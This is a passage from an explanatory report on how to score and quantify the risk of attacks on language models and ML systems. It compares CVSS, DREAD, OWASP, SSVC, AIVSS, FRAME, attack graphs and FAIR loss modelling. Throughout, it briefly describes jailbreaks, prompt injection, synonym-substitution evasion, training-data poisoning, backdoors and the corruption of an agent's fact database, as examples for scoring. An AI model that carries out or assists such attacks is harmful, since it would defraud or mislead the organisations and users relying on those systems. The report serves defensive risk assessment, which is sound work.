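| OWASP Risk Rating | Fifteen factors out of 10, covering the attackers, the weakness, technical harm and business harm | Average likelihood times average impact, which the study divides by 10 |
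| SSVC | A few questions with two or three possible answers, such as whether a working attack exists | A decision tree leads to "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" or "immediate" |

DREAD came from Microsoft. The Risk Rating came from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes guidance on securing software, and is the only one of the four scales that directly covers financial damage and reputation. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) came from Carnegie Mellon. The version used in the study is meant to help a supplier decide how soon to produce a fix, so it is awkward to apply to attacks that have no fix.

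### How the study produced its scores

Experts might have needed months to score 56 attacks on four scales, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI do it. They averaged the three answers to each question and rounded the result to the nearest option. They also read the systems' reasoning and stepped in when they found a mistake. Llama, for example, marked user interaction as "required" because the attacker has to type something, although in CVSS the term means an action by someone other than the attacker.

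They tried the method on nine ordinary software flaws that already had official scores. The AI answers matched every CVSS answer for seven flaws, but every SSVC answer for only one. Even the CVSS result is weak evidence, because the official scores had been public for years and may have been in the systems' training data.

The next table gives the lowest and highest score for each type of attack, and the number of attacks that SSVC classed as "immediate".

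| Type (eight attacks each) | CVSS | DREAD | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC "immediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, with a copy of the model | 6.9–8.5 | 5.8–7.8 | 1.9–3.6 | 6 |
| Jailbreak, prompts only | 5.4–8.2 | 6.6–7.8 | 3.0–3.8 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5.9–9.3 | 6.2–8.0 | 1.9–4.4 | 7 |
| Evasion | 5.9–7.5 | 6.2–7.6 | 2.0–3.5 | 7 |
| Extraction | 6.8–8.6 | 6.2–8.0 | 3.4–3.8 | 8 |
| Inference | 6.8–8.6 | 5.6–8.0 | 3.1–4.2 | 6 |
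| Poisoning | 5.3–9.3 | 5.8–7.8 | 3.7–4.9 | 7 |

SSVC classed 47 of the 56 attacks as "immediate", so a team using it would still have to choose which of those to address first. Six of the eight inference attacks, which reveal only whether a model was trained on a certain text, scored 8.6 on CVSS, higher than any evasion attack. On the OWASP Risk Rating, every poisoning attack scored higher than every evasion attack.

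Mansour Bahar and Wazan focused on how scores varied within each type of attack. For DREAD and the Risk Rating they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. DREAD's damage factor varied by less than 10% in five of the seven types. The largest DREAD figure, 21% for the reproducibility of prompt injection, seems to be an error, because the eight underlying scores give about 15%. Most of the Risk Rating's factors also varied by around 10% or less, and all eight extraction attacks scored 7 for financial damage.

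CVSS and SSVC answers are categories, so the researchers measured their entropy, which is 0 when all eight attacks of a type get the same answer and 1 when they split evenly between two. Attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. For evasion, seven of the eight CVSS metrics had an entropy of 0. For poisoning, four of the five SSVC questions had an entropy of 0.54, because seven attacks got the same answer and one differed. The researchers concluded that existing scales don't distinguish these attacks well enough and that language models need their own scales.

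### The same 7.5 for a bank and a spam filter

The eight evasion attacks all alter text so that a model misclassifies it, for example by replacing words with synonyms. Five scored 7.5 on CVSS and three scored 5.9. The 7.5 describes an attack over the network that is easy to carry out, needs no privileges and no other person's help, and affects only the attacked component. It does high harm to integrity and none to confidentiality or availability. The four answers about access are the same as in the CERT/CC analysts' exercise, so exploitability is again about 3.89 (3.887 to three decimals), but the impact is lower:

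$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times 0.56 \approx 3.595$$

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the sum of 7.482 becomes a score of 7.5. The three attacks that score 5.9 differ only in their high complexity, which lowers exploitability to 2.221.

Even that one difference is doubtful. The "complex" attacks include one that adds typing errors and one that swaps letters for symbols, and phishers already misspell words and insert odd characters without special skill. HotFlip got a "low" complexity rating, although it requires a copy of the model to work out which letters to change.

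Suppose a bank uses a language model to read emailed payment requests and pays those it classes as routine. A fraudster swaps a few words for synonyms, and the bank pays out €200,000. A spammer uses the same attack on a mail provider's filter and gets an advertisement into an inbox. The attack scores 7.5 in both cases, because CVSS doesn't account for the losses a wrong answer causes. An analyst could rate the harm to the spam filter's integrity as low, which gives 5.3, as for the photo album, but a single published score can't be 5.3 for the mail provider and 7.5 for the bank.

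The OWASP Risk Rating does include a score for financial damage. The study gave the synonym attack a 6 out of 10 without considering a particular victim, although this score should differ most between the bank and the mail provider.

### Why poisoning scores spread more widely

The CVSS scores for poisoning run from 5.3 to 9.3, although all eight attacks got the same impact ratings, with low harm to confidentiality, high harm to integrity and none to availability. The scores differ because of how hard each attack is to carry out and whether it affects other components. Best-of-Venom, which adds poisoned examples to the preference data used in training, scored 5.3 because the assessment assumed a difficult attack that requires local access and some privileges. BackdoorLLM scored 9.3 because it was assessed as an easy remote attack that needs no privileges. But BackdoorLLM is a benchmark for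 studying many backdoor attacks, so its score doesn't describe any one of them.

Poisoning depends heavily on access to training data, so a scale that reflects this access is useful. But these scores reflect the access the assessors assumed when they read each paper. The same attack should score differently at the online shop and at the organization that trained its model on its own clinical studies, and each can get a more reliable score by working it out itself than by using a published one.

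### How far to trust the study

Averaging the AI systems' answers could produce a score higher than any single system's. For one jailbreak, GPT-4o's answers gave a CVSS score of 7.9, Llama's gave 7.4 and Perplexity's gave 7.5, but the combined answers gave 8.5. The researchers' corrections may also have affected the variation they were measuring. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical Risk Rating scores, they asked it for distinct ones, and it changed three factors, which would increase variation. But if the AI systems fell back on familiar middling scores, that would reduce variation, and the study can't show which effect was larger.

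The choice of attacks also made some answers nearly certain. Almost all 56 had a proof of concept under SSVC, as expected of attacks from research papers. The answers would have varied more if the sample had included attacks from criminal cases and untested ideas.

Low variation in the scores may also be correct. Eight ways of rewording a message to fool the same classifier could well be equally severe, and eight similar flaws in web browsers might also get similar scores. Mansour Bahar and Wazan didn't score such a group, so their percentages can't show that the scales work worse for AI than for other software. The bank and the spam filter received the same score despite very different losses, which is stronger evidence against using the scores to set priorities.

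### Adjusting the score to the company

Defenders of CVSS would answer with its environmental metrics. If integrity matters a great deal to a company, it multiplies the integrity weight by 1.5, and if integrity matters little, it multiplies the weight by 0.5. For the synonym attack, this gives:

$$\text{Bank: } 6.42 \times (1.5 \times 0.56) + 3.887 \approx 9.28, \text{ rounded up to } 9.3$$

$$\text{Spam filter: } 6.42 \times (0.5 \times 0.56) + 3.887 \approx 5.68, \text{ rounded up to } 5.7$$

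The adjustment gives the bank a much higher score than the spam filter, as it should. It can also account for controls. If a clerk phones the customer before making any large payment, the bank can lower its rating for harm to integrity from high to low, which reduces its score to 6.1.

But the importance of integrity has only three levels. A bank whose model approves €50 refunds and a bank whose model releases €5 million transfers could both reasonably choose "high", and both would get 9.3. Within one bank, the adjustment raises all eight evasion attacks, five to 9.3 and three to 7.7, so it doesn't help the bank choose among them. It also doesn't account for how often anyone will try them. Environmental metrics are still worth using when a company must have a CVSS score.

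### Newer methods

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, reviewed 198 publications that propose attacks or defenses. They gave each threat a severity level and worked out which threats apply to which systems, such as chatbots, agents and models that a company has fine-tuned, based on design choices that include where prompts come from and whether the system keeps learning after release. A company could use this matching of threats to systems as a filter before it scores anything. The shop, whose review classifier keeps learning, would leave poisoning on its list, while the law firm that rents a chatbot would look first at what gets into its prompts. The evidence is mostly published research, so the severity levels don't measure what an attack would cost either company.

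Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, reply to Mansour Bahar and Wazan. They accept that CVSS hardly distinguishes attacks on language models when analysts score them one at a time, and propose scoring whole routes to a goal instead. Their example is a hospital assistant that can read patient records. For each goal, such as leaking the records, they draw a tree of the steps an attacker could take. They score each step's exploitability using the CVSS answers for a similar known flaw. They count the easiest step where an attacker can choose between several, and the hardest where the attacker needs them all. They add impact once, at the goal.

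In one of their illustrations, the easiest way to gain a foothold has an exploitability of 2.8 and the attack that follows has 2.1, so the route gets the lower value, 2.1. A goal that seriously harms confidentiality adds an impact of 3.6, which makes the score 5.7. Controls change the answers used to calculate the score. For example, requiring a person to approve an action changes user interaction from "none" to "required". Nagaraja and Bahsi tried the method on a model of the hospital system and found that many attacks passed through a few shared points that defenders could protect. This is useful for planning controls, but it was a case study on paper and didn't test the scores against real attacks.

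The method also helps least with the simplest evasion. A fraudster who emails the bank needs no foothold, so the route has one step and the score goes back to 7.5. Impact scores remain coarse. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures as high harm to integrity and no other harm, so its impact is about 3.6, the same as for the spam that gets past a filter. They leave monitoring and logging out of the score because these don't make a single attack harder, although detecting suspicious data is one of the main defenses against poisoning.

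OWASP has built a scale specifically for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The new scale starts from a CVSS 4.0 score $B$ and raises it according to what the agent can do:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10-B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

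$F$ is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1, such as whether the agent acts without human approval, which tools it controls and whether it keeps a memory. $T$ is normally 0.97 and depends on whether an exploit exists. $M$ lowers the score to account for controls and ranges from 1 for weak controls to 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's examples concerns the poisoning of stored information rather than training data. An employee corrupts the database where a public relations agent gets its facts, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5, which gives an AIVSS score of 8.9. Strong controls would lower it to 5.9, still slightly above the CVSS score. OWASP calls the minimum multiplier of 0.67 provisional. The project's contributors agreed on it and plan to adjust it when companies report how well their controls work.

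For agents with the same factors as this one, the AIVSS formula shrinks the gap between any two flaws' CVSS scores by almost three-quarters, so a 4-point gap becomes about 1.1 points. In nine of OWASP's ten examples, CVSS scores between 5.3 and 9.4 became AIVSS scores between 8.3 and 10.0. Mansour Bahar and Wazan complained that scores varied too little, and AIVSS reduces the variation further. OWASP warns users not to rank flaws by decimals within a severity band, but most of its own examples fall in the "critical" band, so users who follow this advice can't rank those examples by score.

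The list of factors is more useful than the final score. When an agent's abilities account for most of its score, OWASP advises companies to limit those abilities, for instance by restricting the agent's tools or requiring human approval, rather than focus on a patch. This is sensible when no patch exists. But if the company in the example required a person to approve everything the agent did, the autonomy factor would fall from 1 to 0 and the score only from 8.9 to 8.4, unless the assessor also counted the approval as a mitigation.

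## A risk score built for machine learning

AIVSS and the environmental metrics start from a CVSS score. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) instead presents a scoring method built from scratch for attacks on models. The method is for people who know how a system works but have never studied these attacks. They answer a questionnaire, and software returns a ranked list of attacks, each scored from 0 to 10.

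### From a questionnaire to a score

The system's owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and then answers 33 questions. Eleven cover how bad various failures would be, 18 cover how easily this attacker could cause them, and four describe the model and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit the system. For a model that ranks product reviews, a general question about corrupting labels became one about influencing them, for example by giving feedback on which reviews are helpful. The online shop's staff could answer that question about the dishonest seller without having heard of label flipping.

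The software turns each answer about ease or harm into a number from 0 to 1. It also has a list of nearly 80 attack variants and the conditions each one depends on, such as being able to submit inputs or alter training data. The feasibility $F$ of an attack is the product of the scores for its conditions:

$$F = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n$$

An attack scores 0 if any of its conditions scores 0. Extra rules remove attacks that can't work, such as those that need confidence scores from a system that returns only decisions.

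Multiplying the condition scores tends to rank attacks with fewer conditions higher. If every condition scores 0.8, an attack with five conditions gets 0.33 and one with ten gets 0.11. Poisoning usually has more conditions than evasion, so it tends to score lower. The lower score is fair if each condition is a separate obstacle, but some conditions overlap. For example, altering the training data and influencing the labels count as separate conditions, but the seller at the shop does both with one click.

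The software then takes the logarithm of $F$ and rescales it, so that the easiest attack on the system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0:

$$N = \frac{\ln(F+\varepsilon)-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ is there because zero has no logarithm. The paper doesn't give its value, which affects the scores. If the easiest attack has a feasibility of 0.5 and at least one attack is impossible, an attack with a feasibility of 0.05 gets 0.63 when $\varepsilon$ is a thousandth and 0.82 when it is a millionth.

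Rescaling also makes it hard to compare systems, because the easiest attack on each system scores 1, whether it is a well-protected door lock or an unprotected photo album. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company with several models could merge the models' risks into one list, but that list would mix scores from different scales.

The last two ingredients are the success rate $R$, which comes from published papers, and the impact $I$, which comes from the owner's answers about harm. The likelihood $L$ and the final score $S$ are:

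$$L = N \times R \qquad\qquad S = 10 \times L \times I$$

With a rescaled feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.8, the likelihood is 0.4. If the impact is 0.7, the score is 2.8. Some attacks can work both digitally and physically. At the office door, for example, an attacker might feed in a prepared video or wear printed glasses. For such attacks, the software calculates a likelihood for each route and combines them. Likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2 give $1-(1-0.4)(1-0.2)=0.52$, which raises the score to 3.6.

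### The printed impact formula runs backwards

Shapira and colleagues write that impact increases with the number of harms an attack causes and with their severity. Their formula does the opposite. For harms with severities $s_1, s_2$ and so on, it reads:

$$I = (1-s_1)\times(1-s_2)\times\dots$$

A single harm with a severity of 0.7 therefore has an impact of 0.3, and one with the maximum severity has an impact of 0. The obvious fix is to subtract the whole product from 1, as the same paper does when it combines digital and physical likelihoods. The next table shows both versions for an attack with a likelihood of 0.4 and a single harm.

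| Severity | Score with the printed formula | Score with the repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Reversing the answer scale, so that 0 means very severe, wouldn't fix the printed version. Each additional harm would still multiply the impact by at most 1, so an attack that caused more harms would never score higher and would usually score lower.

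The published results suggest that the software uses the repaired formula and that the error is only in the text. The owners of the review-ranking model considered manipulated rankings its greatest risk, and attacks that manipulate rankings got the highest scores for that model. Under the printed formula, the seriousness of the harm would have lowered those scores.

There is no sign of a published correction. Shapira and colleagues posted the paper on August 24, 2025, and its preprint record still listed only that version a few days later. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, February 2026) applies the method to five satellite systems and describes it in words, without repeating the formula. Anyone who programs FRAME from the paper should use the repaired version.

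### Experts rated the answers after seeing them

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems. Developers and researchers who worked closely with each system filled in the questionnaire and looked at the five highest-ranked attacks. In all six cases, they agreed that these were the most serious. Three specialists in attacks on models then rated the results.

| System | Highest-ranked attack | Score | Specialists' rating of overall accuracy |
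|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks product reviews | Evasion | 5.984 | 9/10 |
| Detects malicious email | Evasion | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Steers mobile network traffic | Backdoor poisoning | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranks product photographs | Evasion | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Directs a satellite's beams | Evasion | 7.389 | 10/10 |
| Judges the relevance of products to searches | Evasion | 5.984 | 8/10 |

The average rating is 9 out of 10, but the specialists had seen FRAME's ranking before they discussed each system and filled in a single questionnaire together. People tend to judge a plausible answer more kindly if they haven't first worked out their own. The joint ratings also make it impossible to tell how much the three disagreed. In a stricter test, each specialist would rank the attacks alone, without seeing FRAME's list, and the researchers would compare the rankings. The ratings do show that the specialists found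 the lists reasonable. They also gave at least one low rating, scoring the relevance of an attack that reconstructs training data at about 2 out of 10, and FRAME had scored that attack low too.

Two systems have a top score of 7.48 and two have 5.984, which is exactly 0.8 times 7.48. The simplest explanation is that the software calculated the same likelihood, 0.748, for evading an email filter, a photograph ranker and two text models, and that only the owners' answers about harm differed. If so, the success rates were less specific to each system than they are meant to be.

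Shapira and colleagues' review-ranking model closely resembles the online shop's classifier, but none of the five attacks ranked highest for it is poisoning. Two are evasion attacks, two slow the system down and one copies the model. The ranking is based on an attacker who posts reviews while posing as a buyer. A shop worried about sellers with many accounts would have to repeat the assessment for that attacker, and might get a different list.

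### Success rates from research papers

The success rates come from a dataset that Shapira and colleagues built by having ChatGPT read papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. For each attack, the software searches for experiments on a similar system with an attacker who had similar knowledge. If it finds no exact match, it widens the search in steps and gives closer matches more weight. For example, if the closest group of experiments averaged 60% success with a weight of 2, and a broader group averaged 90% with a weight of 1, the estimate would be 70%.

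Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. A company with an image classifier will find many similar experiments, while one that sorts text or screens payments will more often depend on loose matches. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. They don't explain how they scored a record, so it's unclear whether the errors are in harmless details, such as a paper's title, or in the success rates, which multiply the final score.

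Even accurate records describe laboratory results. Researchers choose the model and the test data, and they are more likely to publish attacks that work. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite an evaluation in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the target, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything. Lowering the example attack's success rate from 80% to 33% would reduce its score from 2.8 to 1.2. FRAME partly allows for this by matching the attacker's knowledge, but an outsider's attack can still be easier in a published experiment than against a company's live system.

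Shapira and colleagues also use published rates to show the effect of a defense. If adversarial training cuts an attack's success rate to 30%, they multiply its score by 0.3, so evasion of the review-ranking model falls from 5.984 to 1.795. But the original score already includes a success rate, so their method counts success twice. The example attack, with a success rate of 0.8 and a score of 2.8, would fall to 0.84, but the correct result is $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 1.05$. The error is larger for weak defenses. If a defense left the success rate at 0.8, the score would still fall to 2.24. A company should replace the old success rate with the new one and recalculate the score.

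### The score leaves out how often attackers try

FRAME's "likelihood" is, at best, the chance that an attack works once somebody tries it. Suppose two attacks on the shop both have a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.7. Spammers try one a thousand times a year, and someone tries the other about once in fifty years. The shop can expect about 400 successes a year from the first and one every 125 years from the second, but both score 2.8. The published success rates can't show how often attacks are attempted, because researchers decide how many to run, and their experiments aren't a sample of what criminals do.

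Having the owner choose an attacker helps a little, because the assessment then assumes that this attacker exists and ranks what they could do. NIST permits the same cautious approach. This approach works well for finding weaknesses but poorly for predicting which one the attacker will use. FRAME's score includes the harm to the victim but not the attacker's gain. A dishonest seller, for example, wants good reviews at the top of the page and has little to gain from slowing the website down.

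The satellite version shows how easily the feasibility of an attack gets confused with the likelihood that someone will try it. Shigol and colleagues added a weight for the satellite's owner, 0.8 for private and research operators and 0.2 for governments, which usually have stronger protection. A government satellite may be harder to attack, but hostile states may also be far more interested in attacking it. The researchers call the weights rough indicators, not measured probabilities. When they varied some of the weights, attacks that corrupt a model's answers still ranked highest, but this shows only that the ranking doesn't depend much on those particular numbers.

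Raff and colleagues treat the rate of attacks as a separate quantity that affects which model a company should use. They compare an ordinary model that attackers can fool with a hardened one that makes more mistakes on normal inputs. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the hardened model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful and ignores the extra cost of training. If only 0.01% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model's accuracy must be within a hundredth of a percentage point of the ordinary model's, even if the attacks succeed just as often.

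Raff and colleagues estimate that the rate of poisoning by outsiders is about zero, and they found no real cases when they searched. However, they left out attacks that people had carried out by hand, including the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot. The seller who clicks "helpful" from three hundred accounts would also be excluded, so their estimate doesn't show that the shop's risk is low.

### Putting model attacks in a network attack graph

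FRAME describes one model at a time and hardly considers the network around it. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) starts with the network instead, using an attack graph, which maps the routes an attacker could take through a company's systems. Each step has preconditions, such as a reachable server with a known flaw, and completing it makes further steps possible. MULVAL, a free program, draws these graphs automatically from network scans and vulnerability databases. Bitton and colleagues added training data, models and the links between them, so that a route can run from a flawed server to a poisoned model.

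Their example company has a public website, an online prediction service, and a database of training data from which it retrains its model every hour. An attacker has two routes to a wrong prediction. The risk of each route is the product of the chances of completing its steps, multiplied by the impact:

$$\text{Evasion: } 0.61 \times 0.33 \approx 0.20$$

$$\text{Poisoning: } 0.71 \times 0.61 \times 0.35 \times 0.66 \approx 0.10$$

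For evasion, the attacker only has to query the prediction service, while for poisoning they must break into the web server, use it to get into the database, and then successfully poison the model. Poisoning has twice the impact but half the risk, so Bitton and colleagues would deal with evasion first.

This result needs care because the paper's formula conflicts with its example. The formula gives model attacks that perform well a lower chance of success (0.35) than those that perform badly (0.71), but the example gives 0.35 to the poisoning attack, which performs badly. The example makes more sense. Following the formula would give poisoning a score of 0.203 and evasion 0.201, reversing their order.

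The chances are weights that an older version of CVSS assigned to easy, medium and difficult attacks. They describe how hard a step is, so they don't measure how often anyone attempts it either. For the severity of model attacks, Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts to compare pairs of attributes, such as which of two kinds of access is harder to get. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider strong. Unlike FRAME's specialists, each expert answered a separate questionnaire, so the figure does measure agreement among them, but it doesn't show that their judgments are correct.

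The risk of poisoning also depends on how outsiders reach the training data. At the online shop, the seller's clicks go straight into the training set. If poisoning didn't require the two break-ins in Bitton and colleagues' example, its risk would be $0.35 \times 0.66 \approx 0.23$, and it would rank first. A network scanner wouldn't discover that clicks enter the training set, so somebody who knows how the shop trains its model has to add this route to the map.

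A risk matrix doesn't show the attacker's route or the reasons behind a score. On an attack graph, the security team can see that patching the web server would block the poisoning route in the example, without any change to the model. The patch would not prevent evasion, so the company would also have to limit queries or add a second check. An attack graph suits a company that already scans its network and has staff who can keep the graph up to date.

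FRAME takes less work and is more useful to a team that doesn't know which attacks to consider. Its questions also help the team see what it could change, such as who can influence the labels, how thoroughly the training data is checked, and what feedback outsiders see. The payments company could use the answers to support its entry for the chance of harm. It shouldn't copy FRAME's likelihood into the likelihood column, because a colleague could easily misread 0.4 as a 40% chance of an attack this year.

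## Estimating the loss in money

FRAME and the severity scales leave out how often attackers try. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for expressing security risk in money, makes that number a separate estimate. In the current version, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), risk combines how often losses happen with how large they are:

$$\text{annual loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds} \times \text{loss per success}$$

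Multiplying the first two terms gives the loss frequency. The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR*, an introduction to the method, calls the second term "vulnerability". Here the word means the percentage of attempts that turn into losses, not a flaw in a product.

The payments company can split the first term into how often a potential attacker comes into contact with the target and how likely that attacker is to act. Any merchant on its platform could recruit people to dispute a competitor's sales. If the company has 20,000 merchants and one in 100,000 would try this in a given year, it should expect 0.2 attempts a year. Staff can check the one-in-100,000 guess against the number of merchants the company expels for fraud. If it expels 40 a year, they are assuming about one attempt to poison the model for every 200 expulsions.

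FAIR also separates primary losses, such as response costs and lost productivity, from secondary losses, such as fines and damage to reputation. For the payments company, the primary losses are the fees lost on blocked payments and the time analysts spend finding the false disputes. The secondary loss is the business the company loses when merchants leave.

### Simulating the poisoning risk

Staff at the payments company don't know any of the three numbers exactly, so they give each one a range. They can base the chance of success on tests with a copy of the model.

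| Estimate | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 20% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Loss per success | €100,000 | €300,000 | €2.3 million | €900,000 |

The averages assume a triangular distribution, in which values near the most likely one occur most often and the extremes almost never. Its average is the sum of the lowest, most likely and highest values divided by three. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of €81,000 a year, the same as in the risk matrix example. Multiplying the most likely values gives only €12,000, about the same as the expected loss from evasion. A company that asks each expert only for a "most likely" figure can therefore badly understate a risk when the high values are far from the typical ones.

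A simulation shows how the losses would fall from year to year. For each simulated year, a computer does the following:

1. It draws a number of attempts per year and a chance of success from their ranges, and multiplies them to get a rate $\lambda$.
2. It draws the number of successful attacks. The chance of none is $e^{-\lambda}$, so if the rate is 0.17, about 84% of such years pass without a loss.
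3. For each successful attack, it draws a loss from the third range, and it adds up the losses for the year.

Three simulated years might look like this:

| Attempts per year | Chance of success | Rate | Successful attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 35% | 0.04 | 0 | €0 |
| 0.31 | 55% | 0.17 | 1 | €640,000 |
| 0.20 | 48% | 0.10 | 0 | €0 |

With these ranges, about 9,150 of 10,000 simulated years would have no loss. About 640 would have a loss above €500,000, and about 350 a loss above €1 million. The average loss is €81,000 a year, though hardly any year comes close to it. If the company has only €500,000 in reserve, the 640 years with losses above that amount matter more to it than the average does.

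### Whether to buy a control

Suppose a vendor offers the company a service that looks for coordinated disputes before each retraining. It costs €30,000 a year and would halve the loss from a successful attack, from €900,000 to €450,000, because staff would find the cause sooner. It pays for itself if the yearly probability $p$ of a successful attack is high enough:

$$p \times 450{,}000 > 30{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 6.7\%$$

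The company should buy the service if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 6.7%, or about one attack in 15 years. It doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 12% or 25%, because both are above that threshold.

The staff's ranges give a yearly probability of about 1% if all the lowest values are right and about 30% if all the highest are.

| Yearly probability | Average loss avoided | Gain or loss after paying for the control |
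|---|---|---|
| 1% | €4,500 | −€25,500 |
| 5% | €22,500 | −€7,500 |
| 9% | €40,500 | +€10,500 |
| 30% | €135,000 | +€105,000 |

The range includes the break-even probability, so either buying or refusing the service could be a mistake. Buying it when the probability is 1% wastes €25,500 a year, while refusing it when the probability is 30% costs €105,000. If those were the only two possible probabilities, the service would be worth buying as long as the company thought the 30% figure had at least a 20% chance of being right.

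The result also depends on how likely the company considers each value in the range. If every percentage point from 1% to 30% is equally likely, the average is 15.5% and the service clearly pays for itself. If each doubling is equally likely, so that 1% to 2% has the same weight as 10% to 20%, the average is 8.5%. The service still pays for itself, although the true figure is then slightly more likely to be below the break-even point than above it. But if staff think the probability could be as low as 0.1% and weight the wider range in the same way, the average falls to 5.2% and the service no longer pays for itself. The Open Group, which publishes a standard for FAIR analysis, has analysts choose the shape of each distribution, and that choice can determine whether the service is worth buying.

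More research into the probability might not be worth its cost. Under the 8.5% version, knowing the exact probability would save the company at most about €9,200 a year on average, because it could skip the service when it isn't needed. Looking for a cheaper control may be a better use of the time. At €10,000 a year, the same service would be worth buying if the probability were above 2.2%.

The threshold also depends on the loss from a successful attack. If an attack costs €450,000 instead of €900,000, the service pays for itself only above 13.3%, and if it costs €1.8 million, the threshold is 3.3%. The service would also cut the number of simulated years with a loss above the €500,000 reserve from about 640 in 10,000 to about 350, a benefit the average leaves out.

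### Estimating a frequency from zero events

The company has no recorded poisoning attacks. Zero events are still evidence, and their weight depends on how long the company has been watching. If successful attacks happen at a steady rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A common convention is to rule out any rate that would make the observed zero less than 5% likely:

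$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten years without an attack therefore give an upper bound of 0.3 attacks a year, which hardly narrows the staff's range. Lowering the bound to 6.7% would take 45 years without an attack. The company could also pool its experience with similar companies, since nine companies with five years of observation each also provide 45 company-years.

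The bound is the highest plausible rate, not the best estimate, and there is no neutral way to get a best estimate from zero events. For ten years without an attack, Laplace's rule adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without, which gives 1/12, or 8.3%. Another convention counts zero events as half an event, which gives 5%. The service would be worth buying at 8.3% but not at 5%.

The calculation also assumes that staff would have noticed every attack. If they detect only a share $d$ of successful attacks, the zero in their records limits only the rate of *detected* attacks, and the bound on the true rate becomes $3/(nd)$. With 45 company-years and a detection rate of 20%, the bound is 0.33 attacks a year, about the same as the company's own ten years would give if every attack were detected. If nobody knows $d$, the records give no bound on the true rate. Poisoning is especially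 likely to go unnoticed, because a poisoned model can pass ordinary accuracy tests and the company might blame the lost fees on a slow quarter.

The company can estimate its own detection rate by planting false disputes in a copy of the training data and checking whether analysts who don't know about the test find them. If they find four out of ten planted attacks, $d$ is around 40%, and the company would need about 113 company-years to lower the bound to 6.7%. The test covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and it doesn't measure detection at the other eight companies.

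Pooling also fails if the companies' risks aren't independent. Nine companies might all be safe for five years because nobody has published a working attack method, then all be at risk the week after someone does.

### How accurate are expert estimates?

In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed research measuring cyber risk and found that typical and extreme losses from cyber incidents are not exceptional compared with other kinds of loss. They also found that researchers disagree about whether data breaches are becoming more frequent. In *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, a seminar on the same work, Böhme (2021) added that studies differ on how much harm incidents cause, and that biased samples and missing variables cast doubt on many results.

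Woods and Böhme show that in simple comparisons, companies that spend more on security or install more updates can appear to suffer more compromises, presumably because heavily attacked companies have more reason to protect themselves. Once researchers account for the threat and for exposure, meaning how much an attacker can reach, they find that security measures do matter. Böhme reports that exposure explains more of the differences between companies than preventive security does.

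That research covers past losses. Whether experts can forecast future losses depends on their calibration. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true figure about 90% of the time. The payments company could test its analysts by asking each for 90% ranges on 20 figures that it will know next month, such as the number of disputes filed. About 18 of each analyst's ranges should contain the true figure. If only ten do, the ranges are far too narrow.

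*Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a formal version of this test, based on a method that Cooke published in 1991. Experts answer questions with known answers, such as how many new types of ransomware appeared in the past year, and their scores determine how much weight their other judgments get. According to *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021), training can remove an expert's bias, but it is unclear how long the effect lasts. A good score on questions about ransomware also doesn't guarantee good judgment about dishonest merchants.

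Recent tests of experts on AI and cyberattacks measured how much the experts agreed, not how accurate they were. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups estimated probabilities for the same scenario, in which criminals get help from a language model. One group gave higher figures because it thought a model's success at hard hacking exercises would significantly help criminals, while the other was more cautious. Participants also kept asking what the scenario meant. The payments company could avoid some of this confusion by defining an attempt in advance, for example as 50 or more coordinated disputes against one merchant.

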